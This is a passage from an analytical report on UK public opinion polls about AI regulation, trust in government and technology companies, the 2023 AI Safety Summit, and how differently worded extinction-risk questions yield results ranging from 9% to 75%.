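In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. They included the lack of safety evidence before release, a power to stop dangerous activity, and statutory powers to obtain access to models.

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law on frontier AI and said that independent testing before release should not be legally required. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could* that he feared Britain would lose access to the most advanced models. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

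In ControlAI's January 2025 poll, 82% of respondents supported compulsory testing by the institute. ControlAI's published results don't cover the drawback Reynolds described, going without the newest models, so they don't show how many of the 82% would accept it.

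## Polls by news outlets and polling firms on extinction, trust and the summit

Ipsos, YouGov and the news site PoliticsHome, none of which was campaigning for a policy, also published polls around the summit. Their respondents seemed less worried about AI than ControlAI's. Most people in the Ipsos survey thought AI was unlikely to cause human extinction, and YouGov found that fewer than one in five thought first of human survival when AI came up. But Ipsos found that most people thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and YouGov found very little confidence that the government could regulate it.

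### Ipsos on extinction and regulation

Ipsos surveyed 5,098 people aged 16 and over online between 14 and 20 September for *Public attitudes to AI* (2023). They belonged to a random-probability panel of more than 25,000. Ipsos gives tablets and free data to households without internet access, so it can reach people whom other online panels miss. The margin of error for a result near 50% is about 1.4 points, before accounting for weighting.

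Ipsos asked how likely it was that AI would lead to the extinction of the human race. 19% said likely, 54% unlikely and 18% neither, while 9% did not know. Men and people over 65 were more inclined than others to say unlikely. People who knew at least a fair amount about AI chose both "likely" and "unlikely" more often than others did.

Ipsos gave equal prominence in its chart to the shares who thought extinction likely and unlikely. Its key takeaways mentioned only the "one in five" who thought it likely, although nearly three times as many thought it unlikely.

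Ipsos asked whether the UK government was doing too much, too little or the right amount to regulate AI, and 60% said too little, 13% the right amount and 3% too much. Similar shares said that governments working together internationally (64%) and technology companies (57%) were doing too little. Agreement bias cannot explain these results, because Ipsos offered three answers instead of a statement to agree with. This format and a better sample make the Ipsos survey stronger evidence of demand for regulation than ControlAI's.

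The demand was also fairly vague. Only 25% of the sample said they knew at least a fair amount about AI, so presumably many of those who said the government was doing "too little" did not know much about what it was doing.

Support for more regulation also did not depend on a belief that extinction was likely. At least 41% of the sample (60 minus 19) wanted more regulation without thinking extinction likely, even if all of the 19% who thought it likely wanted more regulation too. Answers to Ipsos's other questions suggest what else worried respondents. For national security, 52% saw AI as more of a risk and 13% as more of an opportunity. For society the figures were 39% and 19%, and for the respondents themselves 29% and 22%.

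### Opinion in the week of the summit

YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* appeared in summit week. When AI came up, 18% of people thought first of risks to humanity's survival, and 50% thought first of effects on everyday life, such as jobs and society. These figures had barely changed from 17% and 52% in May, despite six months of publicity about extinction.

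YouGov contrasted these results with the "apocalyptic focus" of front pages, but people who think first of their jobs may still worry about extinction. In the survey, 35% were pessimistic about AI's impact, 35% were neutral and only 16% were optimistic.

YouGov also polled for The Times, which published the results two days after the summit. Wright (2023), in *Nearly half of voters fear AI will take their jobs*, reported that 44% were worried about AI's impact on their jobs, while about a third expected it to make no difference to their careers. The headline overstated the result, since people can worry about changes to a job without expecting to lose it. Only 22% called AI a threat to their career, and 13% called it an opportunity. More people (42%) saw AI as a threat to the integrity of news, while 11% thought it could limit misinformation.

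Savanta surveyed 2,060 people across the UK for PoliticsHome's *Public Supports AI Safety Summit But Thinks Big Tech Has Too Much Influence*. It found that 76% thought it important for the UK to host the summit and 15% did not.

Some Conservative MPs had objected to China's invitation, but 73% of the public thought it important that China attend, and 14% disagreed. The question format probably raised the 73%, because respondents gave up nothing by calling a country's attendance important. Even Brazil, the lowest of the seven countries listed, received 63%, and the United States received the most, at 78%. China's position near the top of that narrow range is better evidence of support for its attendance than the 73% alone. Similarly, the 76% support for hosting the summit shows goodwill towards it but doesn't measure how much people cared about it.

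There was less support for focusing on risks. When asked where the government's focus should lie, 46% wanted equal attention to risks and opportunities, 25% wanted more attention to opportunities and 18% wanted more attention to risks. The question was about the government's focus in general, so these answers do not amount to opposition to a safety summit. Someone who wanted a balance could accept one meeting about risks alongside other work on benefits.

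Savanta also asked people which of six areas of possible harm listed in the government's AI white paper was the most important to discuss with other countries. National security came first, with 31%. This fits Ipsos's finding that people saw the greatest risk there, and gives the government's agenda some support. On a separate list of harms, people worried most about crime and online safety (73%) and employment (70%). Critics could fairly reply that they had wanted the summit to cover employment.

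### Trust in government and companies

YouGov found that 14% of respondents were confident in the ability of British governments to regulate AI. Savanta found that 38% trusted the government to develop policies against AI's risks, while 51% did not. The 24-point gap between 14% and 38% is far too large to be sampling error.

The wording explains part of the difference between the two polls. YouGov asked how confident people were that "current and future UK governments" could regulate AI effectively, so a confident respondent had to expect regulation to work, even under governments not yet elected. Savanta asked only about developing policies to mitigate the risks. Someone could trust ministers to develop such policies and still doubt that they would work.

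The answer options probably mattered too. YouGov's *How much confidence do you have, if any* (2023) lists the replies of 2,805 adults in Great Britain on 26 October as 2%, 11%, 43%, 30% and 14%. If these run in the usual order, from a great deal of confidence to none and then "don't know", 43% had "not very much" confidence. YouGov counts these people as lacking confidence, but some might say they trusted the government if they could answer only yes or no. If 24 of those 43 points were counted as trust, the gap with Savanta would disappear.

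The gap is the same size for technology companies. YouGov found that 18% expected them to develop AI responsibly, while Deltapoll had found that 42% trusted them to make sure their AI was safe. Savanta found that 39% expected AI's overall impact on society and the economy to be positive, while YouGov found that 16% were optimistic about its overall impact. YouGov's results were 23 or 24 points less favourable in all three comparisons. Its answer scales may explain this, or its panel may be more sceptical than the others. Either way, the 14% is poor evidence that people distrusted the government on AI regulation more than they distrusted companies on AI development.

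Comparisons within a single survey are safer than comparisons between surveys. Savanta found similar levels of trust in the government to deal with AI's risks (38%) and to secure its opportunities (40%), which suggests that people were mostly judging the government and not its AI policy. Party loyalty mattered little in YouGov's survey, where 17% of Conservative voters and 13% of Labour voters had confidence in governments' ability to regulate AI.

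A second survey on the Ipsos panel, in March 2024, asked whether people trusted particular institutions to use AI. Ipsos' *Public Trust in AI* (2024) reports that, among adults in work, 28% trusted the UK government when the question referred to "responsible" use and 30% when it referred to "safe" use. For hospitals, the figures were 60% and 58%. The question was the same for both institutions, so the difference must reflect what people thought of them or of the uses they imagined.

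Trust in government was low, but 55% of respondents to Savanta's poll also thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy, while 8% thought they had too little. Ipsos found that seven in ten wanted the UK to take a leading role in addressing AI safety and regulation, although 58% doubted that countries could work together effectively.

Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reported that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants. This figure cannot be compared with the 18% figure from 2023 to measure a trend, because disliking a company is different from doubting that it will act responsibly.

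### Comparing the extinction questions

Between 9% and 75% of British adults appear to take the threat from AI to humanity seriously, depending on the question. The lowest figure is from Rethink Priorities, whose survey asked people to name three likely causes of extinction without giving them a list (Elsey and Moss, 2024, *British public perception of existential risks*). The highest is from a YouGov survey of December 2025, which asked about concern. The table orders the main questions by result.

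| Survey | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsey and Moss, July–August 2024 | 1,452 adults in Great Britain, opt-in | Name the three likeliest causes of extinction in the next 100 years | 9% named AI |
| YouGov, mid-2023 | British adults, opt-in | Choose up to three likeliest causes from a list | 17% chose AI |
| YouGov, summit week 2023 | British adults, opt-in | What comes to mind first about AI? | 18% said risks to human survival |
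| Ipsos, September 2023 | 5,098 UK adults aged 16 and over, random-probability | How likely is AI to lead to human extinction? | 19% likely, 54% unlikely |
| Public First, March 2023 | 2,003 UK adults, online | What is the probability that advanced AI causes extinction within 100 years? | 21% said 10% or more |
| Dupont and colleagues, published July 2024 | UK adults | The same, for a superintelligence | 24% said above 10% |
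| Dupont and colleagues, published July 2024 | UK adults | If we built a superintelligence, would it try to destroy civilisation? | 38% thought so |
| Deltapoll, October 2023 | 1,090 UK adults, online | Do you agree with the extinction statement? | Between 40% and 56% agreed |
| YouGov, December 2025 | About 1,200 UK adults, online | Are you concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity? | 75% concerned |

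Deltapoll asked about priorities, and a person can want governments to work on extinction risk while thinking extinction improbable. At least 40% of UK adults agreed with Deltapoll's statement, while 19% in the Ipsos survey thought extinction likely. If the two samples held similar views, at least 21% of adults endorsed the priority without thinking extinction likely.

Ipsos and Public First both asked people to judge likelihood, and the similarity of their results, 19% and 21%, is partly a coincidence. Public First counted anyone who put the probability at 10% or more, and most people would call a one-in-ten chance unlikely. It also set a limit of a hundred years, while Ipsos's published question has no time limit.

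The reported probability of extinction also depends on how the pollster summarises the answers. Elsey and Moss describe an earlier American survey in which the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, but the median, or middle, estimate was about 15%.

The 38% in the 2024 Public First survey comes from a question by Dupont and colleagues about what would follow if humans developed a superintelligence within thirty years. Because the question removed doubt about whether anyone could build one, it is unsurprising that the share was higher than for the probability question.

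YouGov and Rethink Priorities both asked about causes of extinction, but people chose AI from YouGov's list much more often than they named it in answer to Rethink Priorities' open question. Elsey and Moss recruited their sample through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies, and weighted it by age, sex, ethnicity, region, education and vote. They used a language model to sort the answers into categories and checked the results by hand. Climate change was the most common answer (58%), followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) and cosmic events such as asteroids (25%). AI was named by 9%, just behind natural disasters (10%).

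The number of answers people gave does not explain why AI's share was lower in the open question. Nearly everyone gave Elsey and Moss three causes, while YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen about two on average, so every share should have been higher in the open question. The share for climate change was 20 points higher, but the share for AI was 8 points lower. People chose AI 45% as often as climate change from YouGov's list (17 divided by 38), but named it only 16% as often without a list (9 divided by 58).

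Elsey and Moss offer two tentative explanations. People may not think of AI until somebody mentions it, and then find the danger plausible. Or they may think of it but fear looking silly, and feel able to choose it only when they see it on a list. The first seems more likely to matter in an anonymous online survey, though neither has direct evidence. The two surveys were also a year apart, but concern seems unlikely to have halved in that time, since other measures hardly moved.

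When YouGov asked for people's first thought about AI, 18% thought of survival. Elsey and Moss instead asked about extinction, and 9% thought of AI. Both results measure salience, so neither can show how probable people thought extinction was.

### Extinction polling from December 2025

In YouGov's survey of December 2025, 29% were very concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity and 45% were somewhat concerned, a total that YouGov gives as 75% because of rounding. Another 20% were not very concerned or not concerned at all. The 75% does not show that alarm had quadrupled since Ipsos's 19%, because Ipsos asked about likelihood rather than concern. YouGov's wording was also broader, since a "threat to humanity" may fall short of extinction and "eventually" sets no deadline. Counting only the "very concerned" would reduce YouGov's headline figure to 29%.

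Deltapoll's 2023 finding that 61% were worried about losing control of AI is a closer match, because Deltapoll also asked how worried people were about a named risk. The 14-point difference could reflect growing concern, but the two questions described different dangers.

In April 2026, Opinium polled 2,000 people aged 16 and over for King's College London. It found that 41% were afraid of AI and 24% thought it was positive for humanity.

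The subject returned to the headlines in September 2026, when Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a series of such warnings that week. On 10 September YouGov (2026) also asked Britons whether AI "ending all human life" was a realistic prospect. None of the 2023 questions used this wording, and "realistic" is a weaker term than "likely". Someone who put the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably call it both realistic and unlikely.

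YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals between 2023 and 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. This shows how a national average could hide a change confined to one side of politics, although American figures cannot stand in for British ones.

Most of the British series that allow comparison over time cover short periods or ask broader questions. Answers to YouGov's first-thought question were stable from May to October 2023, and its list of causes showed a clear rise up to mid-2023. Ipsos repeated its question on risks and opportunities in March 2024 and found no significant change, with the share who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity for national security going from 52% to 53%. Its report on that wave has no new figure for extinction.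 Deltapoll's question on AI's overall risks and benefits runs furthest, to June 2026, and shows a modest shift towards risk.

Public First's two probability questions can almost be used to track change over time, but the second was about a superintelligence, and people are warier of more intelligent AI. In December 2023, YouGov found that 47% were comfortable with an AI less intelligent than the average person and 37% with one of human-level intelligence.
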